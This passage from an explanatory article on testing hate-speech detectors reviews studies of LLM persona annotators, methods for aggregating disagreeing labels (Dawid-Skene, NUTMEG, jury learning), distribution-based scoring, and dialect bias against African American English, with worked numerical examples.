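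Hu and Collier then gave six models the traits of individual annotators and asked for each person's label. The effects were small and mixed. On the toxicity survey, a 2023 version of GPT-4 agreed less with individual annotators when given their traits, with kappa falling from 0.24 to 0.20. Across all six models, the average error on the five-point scale shrank by 0.22 points, but the predictions tracked differences between the labels no better than they did without the traits. The traits seem to have moved the models' ratings closer to the human average without helping the models predict who would object to what.

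Personas did much better on survey questions that people's traits strongly predict. On these questions, a model with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variation that a statistical model trained on real answers could explain. Personas may therefore suit a study of voting better than a hate-speech test.

Giorgi and colleagues directly compared personas with people on hate speech. For each of 136,000 human labels, they gave SOLAR-10.7B, a small open model from 2023, the annotator's traits and had it label the same post. The personas differed significantly on only 3.3% of the combinations of annotator trait and target trait, compared with 46% for people.

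Where people and personas both showed a difference, the strength and direction of the two differences were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.105). In one shared pattern, men and male personas both leaned towards the more hateful label when they disagreed with others about posts attacking gay people. Three other small models gave similar overall results. SOLAR matched the human labels only 66% of the time even without a persona, so a stronger model might do better.

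Later models also tend to give similar answers whatever the persona. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B with 21 personas on 500 HateXplain posts. Within categories such as race or religion, GPT-OSS's personas agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.81 to 0.86. Human annotators in the German study reached only 0.43 to 0.49, on a different set of comments. Qwen3's answers varied more by persona, with alphas of 0.52 to 0.66, but every persona made them match the HateXplain labels less well than using no persona.

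A model can be more accurate at labelling hate speech but worse at imitating people with particular political views. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) reports that models with more safety training labelled hate speech more accurately than "uncensored" ones, at 69.0% against 64.1%, but were less influenced by political personas.

### Political personas

Political views divide personas more than any other trait. In Yang and colleagues' work, agreement between Mistral-Medium's personas was only 0.57 for political views, but at least 0.83 in every other category.

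In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had each language model they tested complete a political questionnaire under 200,000 invented personas, then kept the personas whose answers were furthest to the left or right. Under these personas, the models labelled 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that people had labelled hateful. The table shows the share of these posts that three models from 2024 flagged under left-wing and right-wing personas.

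| Posts attacking | Llama-3.1-8B, left / right | Qwen2.5-32B, left / right | Llama-3.1-70B, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 54% / 37% | 70% / 51% |
| Communists | 65% / 43% | 51% / 39% | 69% / 55% |
| Conservatives | 56% / 42% | 43% / 51% | 54% / 62% |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 45% / 51% | 56% / 68% |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas were stricter than right-wing ones, flagging more posts regardless of the target. In the two larger models, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive to attacks on their own side. Changing the flagging threshold could correct the first pattern but not the second.

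An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal this slant. On 10,000 posts about other groups, such as women and Muslims, adding personas changed each model's average accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The personas were deliberately extreme, so milder ones would probably differ less, and Civelli and colleagues did not compare the personas with real partisans. People's politics do affect their labels, but these results cannot show how much real conservatives and liberals differ.

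### Group differences or stereotypes of them

Even personas that differ may be reproducing how the model's training text describes a group. The best argument for personas comes from *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, where Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini on 1,200 machine-written statements about six minorities. With simple personas such as "You are Muslim", Gemini usually detected more hate when the persona belonged to the targeted group. With a female persona, it missed 60% of the hateful statements about women, compared with 69% with a male persona.

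Without any persona, Gemini missed only 46%. For all six groups, the plain prompt had a higher F1 than either persona, although the paper's text says that it usually fell between the two. The personas seem to have made Gemini less sensitive to hate in general, with those from the targeted group reducing its sensitivity less.

More elaborate personas did not reliably fix this. Gemini wrote biographies based on Wikipedia articles related to each post. For a post against immigration, the Catholic persona was Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout member of a small-town parish who worries about moral decline and wants stricter border controls. Such a person is plausible, but many Catholics are immigrants. With these biographies, Gemini missed 27% of anti-Black statements when playing a Black person and 18% when playing a white one, the opposite of the intended effect. The study also had no labels from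 members of the six groups, so even a persona with a high F1 might label posts very differently from the people it represents.

Yang and colleagues found that the right-wing persona matched HateXplain's labels much better than the left-wing one in two of their three models. But all three models flagged too much by HateXplain's standard, so a persona that flags less will score better even if it does not imitate anyone well. HateXplain does not record its annotators' traits, so the researchers used sentiment and common-sense tasks to compare personas with real groups. On those tasks, personas barely changed how well the models matched the groups, and often made the match worse for older African Americans.

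Giving a model a persona can reverse a difference found between groups of human annotators. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked 293 students and staff at a university to label 20 posts and report their Myers–Briggs personality type. People of the "Feeling" types generally called more posts hateful than "Thinking" types did. When the researchers assigned these types to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the "Thinking" personas leaned more towards "hateful". The human pattern is uncertain because the survey was small and not representative, but a tester who used the personas in place of the survey would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

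So far, personas have mostly failed to reproduce real group differences in hate-speech labels. Most of these studies used small or older models, and none has shown that a current model can replace a panel from a targeted group. In the YouTube study of predictions across political groups, people were not very good at predicting other groups' judgments either.

### Where model labels help

There is still a strong case for using models in several parts of the work. They are cheap enough to label a whole collection, which lets a tester find rare kinds of abuse that a few thousand human labels would miss. A fixed version with fixed settings is also much more consistent than people, who often change their labels when asked again, though it can be consistently wrong, as it was about border control. To keep the version fixed, it is safer to run an open model locally than to use an online service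 whose owner may update the model.

Models can also spare people from reading harmful material, which was an explicit aim for Hakimi and colleagues. Their annotators read 5,000 comments, while the models processed all 25,974. If the researchers had also relied on models for the test, nobody would have needed to read any comments, but the researchers would have missed the border-control problem.

Models are most reliable on clear cases. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a collection of machine-written posts labelled by six model judges. Three people checked each of 400 posts, and the judges matched the human majority on 87% of them. Where all three people agreed, the judges matched them on 276 of 281 posts, or 98%. These figures imply that the judges matched the majority on only about 61% of the other 119 posts, where the annotators disagreed. This suggests having models label the clear posts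 so that people can concentrate on the disputed ones.

It is hard to know which posts are disputed before people have labelled them. Gajewska and colleagues suggest using personas as a first filter and sending posts to people based partly on the model's confidence. But Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that models were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable. The detectors in the German study were also sometimes overconfident. Those trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's.

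Disagreement between different models is probably a better guide to which posts need human labels than one model's confidence, and a small sample of human labels can show which topics need more attention. Neither method will find a coded insult that every model misses, so people should also label some posts chosen at random or suggested by members of targeted groups.

*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) supports this kind of mixed approach with an experiment on posts from a white supremacist forum. The task was to identify claims worth fact-checking. The paper leaves open whether models could replace annotators from more varied backgrounds, who are often the annotators a tester most needs for hate speech.

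### Prediction and consent

Suppose a future model could predict perfectly how any Muslim annotator would label a post. A tester could use it to estimate how often a detector misses posts that Muslims find hateful, much as a pollster estimates the result of an election. But the predictions would lack the authority of a representative panel, just as even a perfect poll can't replace an election. The panel's authority comes from giving people an equal say, and a company that only predicts their answers gives them no say.

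Human panels also have limited authority, since nobody elects the annotators. But each annotator gives their own judgment and can refuse to take part, object to the question, explain a label or change it after hearing an argument. When a language model annotates as a persona, the tester writes that persona and can rewrite it until the answers are convenient.

Whether a language model can replace human annotators depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A platform that only wants to forecast which posts users will report needs only accurate predictions. But to claim that Muslims helped set the standard its detector meets, it needs judgments from Muslims themselves. Anyone publishing a detector's score should therefore state whether people or a model supplied the labels. "90% recall on posts that 40 Muslim annotators called hateful" is a different claim from "90% recall on posts that a model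 predicted Muslims would call hateful", and the second should also include the model's error rate against real annotators.

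## Combining divided labels and scoring a detector

Even with labels from real people, a tester has to decide how to score a detector when those people disagree. Suppose a general pool of annotators and a panel from the targeted group label the same 1,000 posts, and the tester takes the majority view within each. The detector flags 220 of the posts:

| Who calls the post hateful | Posts | Flagged |
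|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 135 |
| Targeted group only | 100 | 20 |
| General pool only | 50 | 30 |
| Neither | 700 | 35 |

The general pool labels 200 posts hateful. The detector catches 165 of them, a recall of 82.5%, and flags 55 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 6.9%. The targeted group labels 250 posts hateful. The detector catches 155 of those (62%) and flags 65 of the other 750 (8.7%). By the targeted group's labels, the detector misses more hateful posts and raises more false alarms.

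Even a detector that copied the general pool perfectly would catch only 150 of the 250 posts the targeted group flagged, or 60%. Against the pool's own labels, the same detector would have 100% recall and no false positives. The score a tester reports therefore depends heavily on how the combining rule treats posts on which the two groups disagree.

### One label for each post

Majority vote labels post i as hateful if

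(1/n) Σⱼ yᵢⱼ > 1/2

where n is the number of annotators and yᵢⱼ is 1 if annotator j calls the post hateful and 0 otherwise. The rule assumes that every annotator is equally reliable and that the more common view is the correct one. If the tester merges the two panels and only a tenth of the annotators belong to the targeted group, the vote will mostly reproduce the general pool's labels, and the detector's recall will be close to 82.5%.

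Dawid and Skene's method drops the first assumption and keeps the idea of a single truth. It looks for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. Xu and Jurgens write the quantity it maximises as:

Σᵢ log Σ_z p(z) Πⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ)

- z is the post's true label, which nobody observes, and p(z) is how common that label is.
- aⱼ stands for annotator j's error rates: how often that person misses hateful posts and how often they flag harmless ones.
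- The product over j is the probability of all the labels on a post if z were the truth. The formula adds up both possible truths because the tester doesn't know which is right.

A computer can start from the majority labels, use them to estimate each annotator's error rates, use those rates to revise the labels, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose 20% of posts are hateful. Annotator A flags 90% of hateful posts and 2% of harmless ones, while B and C each flag 60% of hateful posts and 20% of harmless ones. If only A flags a post, the probability of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for a hateful post and 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128 for a harmless one. Weighting these probabilities by how common each kind of post is gives a 74% chance that the post is hateful, although two of the three annotators did not flag it.

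This works well if A is simply more careful than B and C. But the method estimates A's error rate by comparing A's labels with labels inferred largely from everyone else's. If only one annotator recognises a coded insult, that person will seem to be flagging harmless posts. The method then raises their estimated error rate and gives their other flags less weight too, whereas a majority vote would weight all annotators equally.

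### A separate truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, also estimate how reliable each annotator is, but they give every group its own true label for each post. Under their model, the chance that annotator j, who belongs to group k, gives post i the label y is:

P(y) = θⱼ × [y = Tᵢₖ] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(y)

- Tᵢₖ is group k's true label for the post. The square bracket equals 1 if y matches it and 0 if not.
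- θⱼ is how often the annotator labels with care.
- ξⱼ(y) is how often the annotator picks y when labelling carelessly.

NUTMEG compares annotators with their own group, so someone who shares an unpopular view with other members no longer looks careless. The tester could apply it to the 1,000 posts to try to recover two ground truths, and would then report a recall of 82.5% against one and 62% against the other.

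Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on synthetic data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels as the groups' true labels differed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels and did even better for the majority. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes each item has only one true label.

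The simulated annotators fit NUTMEG's assumption that every careful member of a group gives the same label. Members of real groups rarely all agree. In the study of reclaimed slurs, agreement within each community was so low that a single "Black" or "LGBTQIA+" label for a post would have misrepresented many members. NUTMEG would treat much of that disagreement as carelessness.

Small groups also need many more labels. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10%. If no member of a group has labelled a post, NUTMEG can estimate the group's label from how it usually labels posts that the other groups labelled the same way as this one. This is risky for coded insults, because if everyone else labelled the post "not hateful", the method will probably assign that label to the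 missing group too.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained detectors on labels from POPQUORN, the US collection matched to the population, and measured how well they predicted the spread of labels within each group. NUTMEG's labels helped for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers suggest that the offensiveness labels did not vary systematically by group. This fits the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues, which found no clear effect of any single trait in POPQUORN. A tester should therefore check that groups really differ before giving each its own set of true labels.

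### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Many posts never reach enough annotators from the group they attack. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to predict the missing ratings. One language model reads a post and names the group it targets. A second predicts how a given annotator would rate the post, using a written description of that person's traits, online habits and experience of abuse. The system then averages the predictions for members of the targeted group:

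rating(x) = (1/|G|) Σⱼ f(x, dⱼ), for every annotator j in G

Here x is the post, G is the set of annotators in the predicted target group, dⱼ is the description of annotator j, and f is the predicted rating.

The researchers tested this on the large US toxicity survey, whose ratings run from 0 to 4. Their model was off by 0.59 points on average when predicting the targeted group's average rating, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. On posts that the targeted group found at least somewhat offensive, which matter most to a hate-speech test, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80, still almost a full step on the scale.

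The system can consult the right group only if it identifies which group a post targets. On 100 posts the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of them for 81%. It would presumably do worse on coded language, where outsiders most need the group's help.

The predictions may also depend less on group membership than they appear to. Fewer than 9% of the distinct descriptions fitted more than one annotator, so the second model could have learned individual habits, as models in later work did with rare demographic profiles. Race and whether a person thinks toxic posts are a problem were among the most useful information. With these and the types of social media a person used, the model did about as well as with the full set of demographic traits. A tester who wants to collect less personal information could start with those questions.

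Averaging the judgments of targeted people assumes that their view should prevail. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone shares this moral position. They also suggest sending a post to human moderators when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's, which requires less commitment to that position.

### A jury chosen by the user

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave the choice of group to whoever runs the detector. That person fills 12 seats by specifying traits, for instance six women and six men, three of them Black. The system then works as follows:

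1. A model trained on the US toxicity survey predicts how each annotator in the survey would rate the new post. It uses the text, the annotator's traits and that person's other ratings.
2. The system randomly draws 12 annotators who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
3. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages.

As a formula:

score(x) = median over juries J of (1/12) Σⱼ f(x, j), for every juror j in J

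A score of 1 ("slightly toxic") or higher counts as toxic. Taking the median limits the damage if the model is badly wrong about a few people, but not if it misjudges most members of a group. The rule also relies on whoever picks the jurors having a good reason for the mix. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist detector.

Replacing a single juror can change the detector's decision. Suppose members of group A would rate a post 0.65 on average and members of group B 1.85. A jury with nine A members and three B members averages 0.95, and the post stays up. Replacing one A member with a B member raises the average to 1.05, and the detector flags the post. The system can search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, which shows a moderator how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors. The user can also reserve seats by topic,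 for example by adding seats for women when a post concerns women's rights.

Eighteen moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord or Reddit, designed juries for an imaginary platform, and Gordon and colleagues could analyse 16 of these juries. Non-white people's share of the juries was 2.9 times their share of the survey's annotators, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times as large. The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the decisions made by a standard detector trained on combined labels, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. The reversed decisions tended to concern divisive comments, on which two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

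The make-up of the juries may not explain the whole 13.6%, because the standard detector was also a different, less accurate model. On comments with ten human ratings, it missed the average rating by 0.41 points, while the jury model, given the same ten people, missed it by 0.27. So some decisions would probably have changed even if the moderators had chosen juries with the same mix of people as the survey. Running the jury model with that mix would have separated the effect of the juries' make-up from the effect of changing models.

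A tester can use a simulated jury to explore which posts' labels depend on the choice of annotators. Like personas, a simulated jury cannot supply the ground truth on its own, because its votes are predictions of what people would say. It also leaves out deliberation, in which real jurors hear one another's arguments and may change their minds.

### Scoring without a single right answer

A tester can also skip the combined label and compare the detector with the whole range of answers. The simplest way uses soft labels. If pᶜ is the share of annotators who chose category c and qᶜ is the share the detector predicted, the Manhattan distance is:

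D = Σ |pᶜ − qᶜ|, added up over all categories c

D runs from 0 to 2. With only two categories, it is twice the gap between the actual and predicted shares. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful and the detector predicts that 90% will, D is 0.6.

On a graded scale, the Manhattan distance doesn't account for how far apart the grades are. If everyone rates a post 2 out of 5, a prediction that everyone will choose 3 and a prediction that everyone will choose 5 both have a distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, so it is 1 for the first prediction and 3 for the second.

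Small panels make either distance hard to interpret. Suppose half the population finds a post hateful and the detector predicts 50%. With three annotators, the observed share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and this perfect prediction would have an average distance of 0.50. With 20 annotators, the average would be 0.18. Testers should calculate this minimum before attributing the whole distance to the detector's errors.

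Shares also hide who disagrees. A post that half the annotators call hateful may have split every group evenly, or it may have offended all the targeted annotators and none of the others. Scoring against individuals can separate these cases. For yes-or-no labels, the average error per annotator is:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ |tᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ|

where N is the number of posts, n is the number of annotators on each, tᵢⱼ is what annotator j said about post i and pᵢⱼ is what the system predicted that person would say. An ordinary detector gives everyone the same answer, so its error on a post is just the share of annotators who disagree with it.

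Averaging that error within each group shows whose ratings the detector predicts worst. In the jury study, the standard detector's predictions differed from individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points overall, 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury model's errors were 0.61 overall, 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators. A tester who wants one figure can report the error for the worst-served group, which improves only when the detector does better for that group. Among the racial groups in this comparison, that figure fell from 1.12 with the standard detector to 0.65 with the jury model.

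The worst-group score is unreliable when groups are small. If a detector truly has 80% recall for each of ten groups, but each estimate has a standard error of three points, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 75%. Testers should therefore report a margin of error for each group and choose the groups before seeing the results.

The Learning with Disagreements competition has helped develop these measures. Its 2023 edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), covered hate speech, misogyny and offensiveness, and scored systems with F1 and cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a system gives to the observed labels. The next edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), dropped both measures, partly because later work had found that cross-entropy can rank predictions in counterintuitive ways. Teams had to predict either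 the shares of labels or each annotator's label. For categories, the organisers used Manhattan distance and error per annotator; for ratings, they used Wasserstein distance and a scaled version of the individual error.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions for the 2025 edition, whose four datasets concerned sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. PromotionGo, the team that came first at predicting label shares for irony, used a modest multilingual language model and enlarged its training data with altered examples, such as ones with swapped words. Two other teams showed a language model some of each annotator's past labels, used it to predict that person's next label, and added up the predictions to get the shares. Another team found that annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions more than other traits did. Hate-speech testers can use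 the same measures, but these results don't establish what works best for hate speech, where identity may matter in other ways.

### How inconsistency and disagreement limit a score

Comparing a detector with every individual label has a drawback, because some labels are slips. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a correction. It aims to recover each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same post many times. For yes-or-no labels it has four steps:

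1. Measure r, how often people contradict themselves when they label a post twice.
2. Work out p, the chance that a single label differs from the person's primary label. Two answers conflict when exactly one of them is a slip, so r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Correct the share s of hateful labels on each post: s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p). Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.
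4. Draw new labels at random in the corrected proportions and score the detector against those.

When Abercrombie and colleagues had people relabel posts after two weeks, r was 0.256, which gives a p of about 0.15. If 40% of annotators called a post hateful, the corrected share is (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about 36%. The correction slightly increases the majority's share.

The correction can affect small minorities much more. With the same p, it reduces the share of "hateful" labels on a post from 10% to zero. If the annotators who chose that label all belong to the targeted group and recognise a coded insult, the method discards the most informed labels. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating p separately for posts with different levels of disagreement, since people probably contradict themselves less on nearly unanimous posts. A tester who has labels from several groups could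 reduce it further by correcting within each group.

The researchers applied the method to Jigsaw's toxicity task, on which detectors had reached an AUC of 0.95. They scored an imaginary detector that always gives the majority label. It would get a perfect 1 on the ordinary test, but it got 0.73 against people's corrected individual labels. The same correction made little difference for object recognition, where people rarely disagree.

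The two figures describe different systems, although the paper's abstract presents the change from 0.95 to 0.73 as a correction. Real detectors achieved 0.95, while 0.73 is the AUC of a perfect predictor of the majority label when it is scored against the judgments of everyone affected. A detector could exceed 0.73, because AUC rewards ranking, and a detector that output the exact share of people who object would rank posts more finely than one that answers only yes or no.

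The same kind of ceiling applies to the 1,000 posts. The detector agrees with the general pool's majority on 910 posts and with the targeted group's on 840, an average of 87.5% if both groups count equally. No detector could average more than 92.5%, because any answer on a post that divides the groups contradicts one of them. A better model could therefore gain at most five percentage points, and the remaining 7.5 points are lost to disagreement between the groups.

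Gordon and colleagues suggest that a pilot of about 1,000 examples is enough to estimate the ceiling, so a team can find out early whether people disagree too much on its question for a single detector to satisfy them.

### Which people and posts detectors get wrong

Lowmanstone and colleagues found that 15 prediction methods were less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, that increase would turn a typical error of 1 point into one of about 1.2.

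The pattern did not depend on any one family of methods. But someone who clicks at random disagrees with others and is impossible to predict, so carelessness could account for part of the pattern. The study doesn't show how much of the extra error falls on careful people with unusual views.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, looked at posts instead of people. Their dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, collected between June and August 2026. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not, and they split on 34% of them. When the annotators labelled a small set of comments a second time, they gave the same answer for 93% of them, so a large part of their disagreement was probably stable.

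OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two detectors trained on the majority labels were wrong on 30% to 45% of the contested comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. Annotators disagreed with the majority a third of the time on the contested comments.

The kinds of error are more revealing. GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of the trained detectors had similar overall scores, with F1 values of 0.80 and 0.77 when both classes counted equally. Their mistakes mostly went in different directions:

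| | Trained detectors | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that were false alarms | 42–58% | 71–86% |
| Missed, of comments all three annotators called sexist | 12–26% | 3–11% |

Bazaid and Zubiaga read 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both trained detectors correctly passed. The largest category, with 35 comments, was religious advice about modesty, such as a reminder that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labeled 23 of these not sexist. The trained detectors more often missed sexism without open insults, including claims about women's proper role. A platform that chose between GPT-5.6 Terra and a trained detector on F1 alone would not know whether its choice would remove more religious speech or leave up more sexism.

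GPT-5.6 Terra also agreed with some annotators more than others. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two annotators who labeled just over half the comments sexist, and 73% of the time with the one who labeled 35% sexist. The trained detectors' agreement with the same three annotators differed by at most three percentage points.

Training on soft labels did not solve the problem. It generally moved predictions closer to the annotators' shares on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, as one would expect if the detector had become less certain about everything. No model reliably identified which comments people would disagree about. The best AUC for this task was 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple method based on word counts. It is therefore hard to send only disputed posts to human moderators.

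### One action for each post

Gordon and colleagues observe that a site must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if its detector correctly predicts that 60% of people would object. Milder actions, such as a warning label or human review, give the site more options, but it still has to pick one for each comment.

That requires a threshold. Suppose leaving a post up does harm M to each person who finds it hateful, and removing it does harm F to each person who finds it harmless. If a share s of people find it hateful, removal does less harm when:

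s > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 33% if leaving hate up is twice as harmful. F and M represent how bad each kind of mistake is, so no set of labels can supply them.

The share s depends in turn on how much each group's answers count. In the earlier panel of 20, s for one post was 55% when the two groups counted equally and 35% with population weights. At a threshold of 50%, the post comes down only under equal weights. At 33%, it comes down under either weighting.

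Jury learning lowered the error for every racial group by predicting a different rating for each person, but a site that removes a post removes it for everyone. In the example of 1,000 posts, suppose the platform retrains its detector to catch 70 of the 100 posts that only the targeted group calls hateful, up from 20. Recall for that group rises from 62% to 82%. By the general pool's labels, the detector makes 50 more mistakes, and its false positive rate rises from 6.9% to 13.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on which group should set the standard for those posts.

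Most evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without defining which gaps are acceptable, so fairness measures do not settle the matter either. Xu and Jurgens suggest borrowing explicit criteria from other work on fairness in machine learning. One such criterion is equal recall for every group, which the original detector fails by 20.5 percentage points.

But a platform could shrink that gap without protecting anyone better. If the detector stopped flagging the 30 posts that only the general pool calls hateful, recall against the pool would drop from 82.5% to 67.5%. The gap would narrow to 5.5 points, but the detector would catch no more of the posts that the targeted group finds hateful. Requiring a minimum recall for every group and a maximum false positive rate would not reward that change. Someone still has to choose and defend the two limits, preferably before seeing how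 the detector scores.

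## Checking for false alarms on dialect and reclaimed slurs

A platform can limit the false positive rate for every group and still remove one group's harmless posts, because the limit covers only posts that the ground truth counts as harmless. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for African American English (AAE), where it can arise in four steps:

1. Testers collect posts by searching for slurs and swearwords. Some of these words are common in everyday AAE, so the collection contains a larger share of AAE than the platform does.
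2. Annotators who do not know the dialect mistake jokes and friendly greetings for abuse.
3. The detector learns from their labels to treat features of AAE as signs of abuse.
4. Testers score the detector on other posts from the same collection. The same kind of annotators labelled these, so the detector's mistakes count as correct answers.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 posts in AAE. A general pool of annotators calls 200 of them hateful, while AAE speakers call only 50 hateful, all among those 200. A detector flags 190 of the 200, including 45 of the 50.

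| | By the general pool's labels | By AAE speakers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 190 of 200 (95%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Precision | 190 of 190 (100%) | 45 of 190 (24%) |
| False positive rate | 0 of 800 (0%) | 145 of 950 (15.3%) |

The detector is nearly perfect when scored against the pool's labels, but people who speak the dialect judge about three-quarters of the posts it flags to be harmless.

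### The 2019 studies

Two years before *Annotators with Attitudes*, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large collections of tweets that online workers had labeled. To identify each tweet's dialect, Sap, Card and colleagues used a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built by combining 60 million tweets from known locations with census data on who lived there. The model uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that it is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English, the kind associated with white users.

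In the first collection, of 24,783 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the second, of about 100,000, it correlated with "abusive" at 0.35. The correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was close to zero, so a platform that removes only hate speech may have less of a problem with false alarms on AAE than one that removes anything offensive.

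A detector trained on the first collection exaggerated the link. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators did not label offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%).

Both results are possible because nearly all the AAE tweets in the test data were labeled "offensive". The detector wrongly flagged 46.3% of the others but made errors on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so the others made up at most about 12% of the total. Calling every AAE tweet offensive would have matched the labels at least about 88% of the time. A tester who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the detector served AAE speakers better.

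Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple detector on each of five collections, including the two above. They ran the detectors on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. In nine of 11 comparisons, the detectors gave AAE-aligned tweets the negative label significantly more often. The largest gap was for "offensive", which one detector applied to 17.3% of AAE-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones, a ratio of about 2.7.

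Davidson and colleagues also found signs of the first two steps. AAE was over-represented in the 24,783-tweet collection because the search list included words that AAE speakers used often on Twitter. In the collection of about 100,000 tweets, 48% of the workers who labeled the tweets were in Venezuela. Its creators had not checked whether this affected the labels or whether the workers understood English well enough.

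### Other explanations for the gap

Neither study had AAE speakers label the tweets. Sap and colleagues say they assumed the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. If the AAE tweets contained more abuse by AAE speakers' own standards, part of the gap in flagging would be justified. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but comparing how often a detector flags each dialect cannot test it.

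Part of the correlation could also come from how the dialect is identified. The model infers AAE from words, and some of those words make a detector more likely to flag a tweet. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this problem using 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race. The detector trained on the first collection labelled tweets by African American users offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. This gap is smaller than the twofold gap they found using inferred dialect, as expected if many Black users do not tweet in AAE, but it does not depend on inferring dialect from words.

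Davidson and colleagues tried to separate dialect from vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The n-word spelled with a final "a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in about 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, most of the gaps between the two groups shrank and some reversed. The detector with the largest overall gap labelled 58% of AAE-aligned tweets hate speech, compared with 65% of white-aligned ones, though it still labelled AAE-aligned tweets offensive 1.2 times as often.

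Among tweets containing the b-word, however, one detector labelled 7.4% of the AAE-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, a wider gap than it showed overall. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain much, but not all, of the original disparity. This comparison is also imperfect, since two groups can use the same word differently.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

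If annotators misread AAE because they do not recognise it, telling them which tweets are in AAE should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets, collecting five labels per tweet in each version of the task. One group of workers saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race.

Workers said whether each tweet could offend anyone, and the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. For the AAE tweets, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers knew the dialect, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Knowing the dialect did not significantly change whether workers were offended themselves. When a third version of the task asked them to consider the author's likely race, the average score for their own offense fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

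The workers may have used the information to understand the tweets better, though someone told that a tweet is in AAE may still not know what it means. They may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise, and 75% of the workers were white. Both explanations predict lower ratings. The experiment shows that the labels depended on missing context, but without AAE speakers' labels for the same tweets, it can't show which set of labels was closer to how those speakers understood the tweets.

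### Newer detectors and language models

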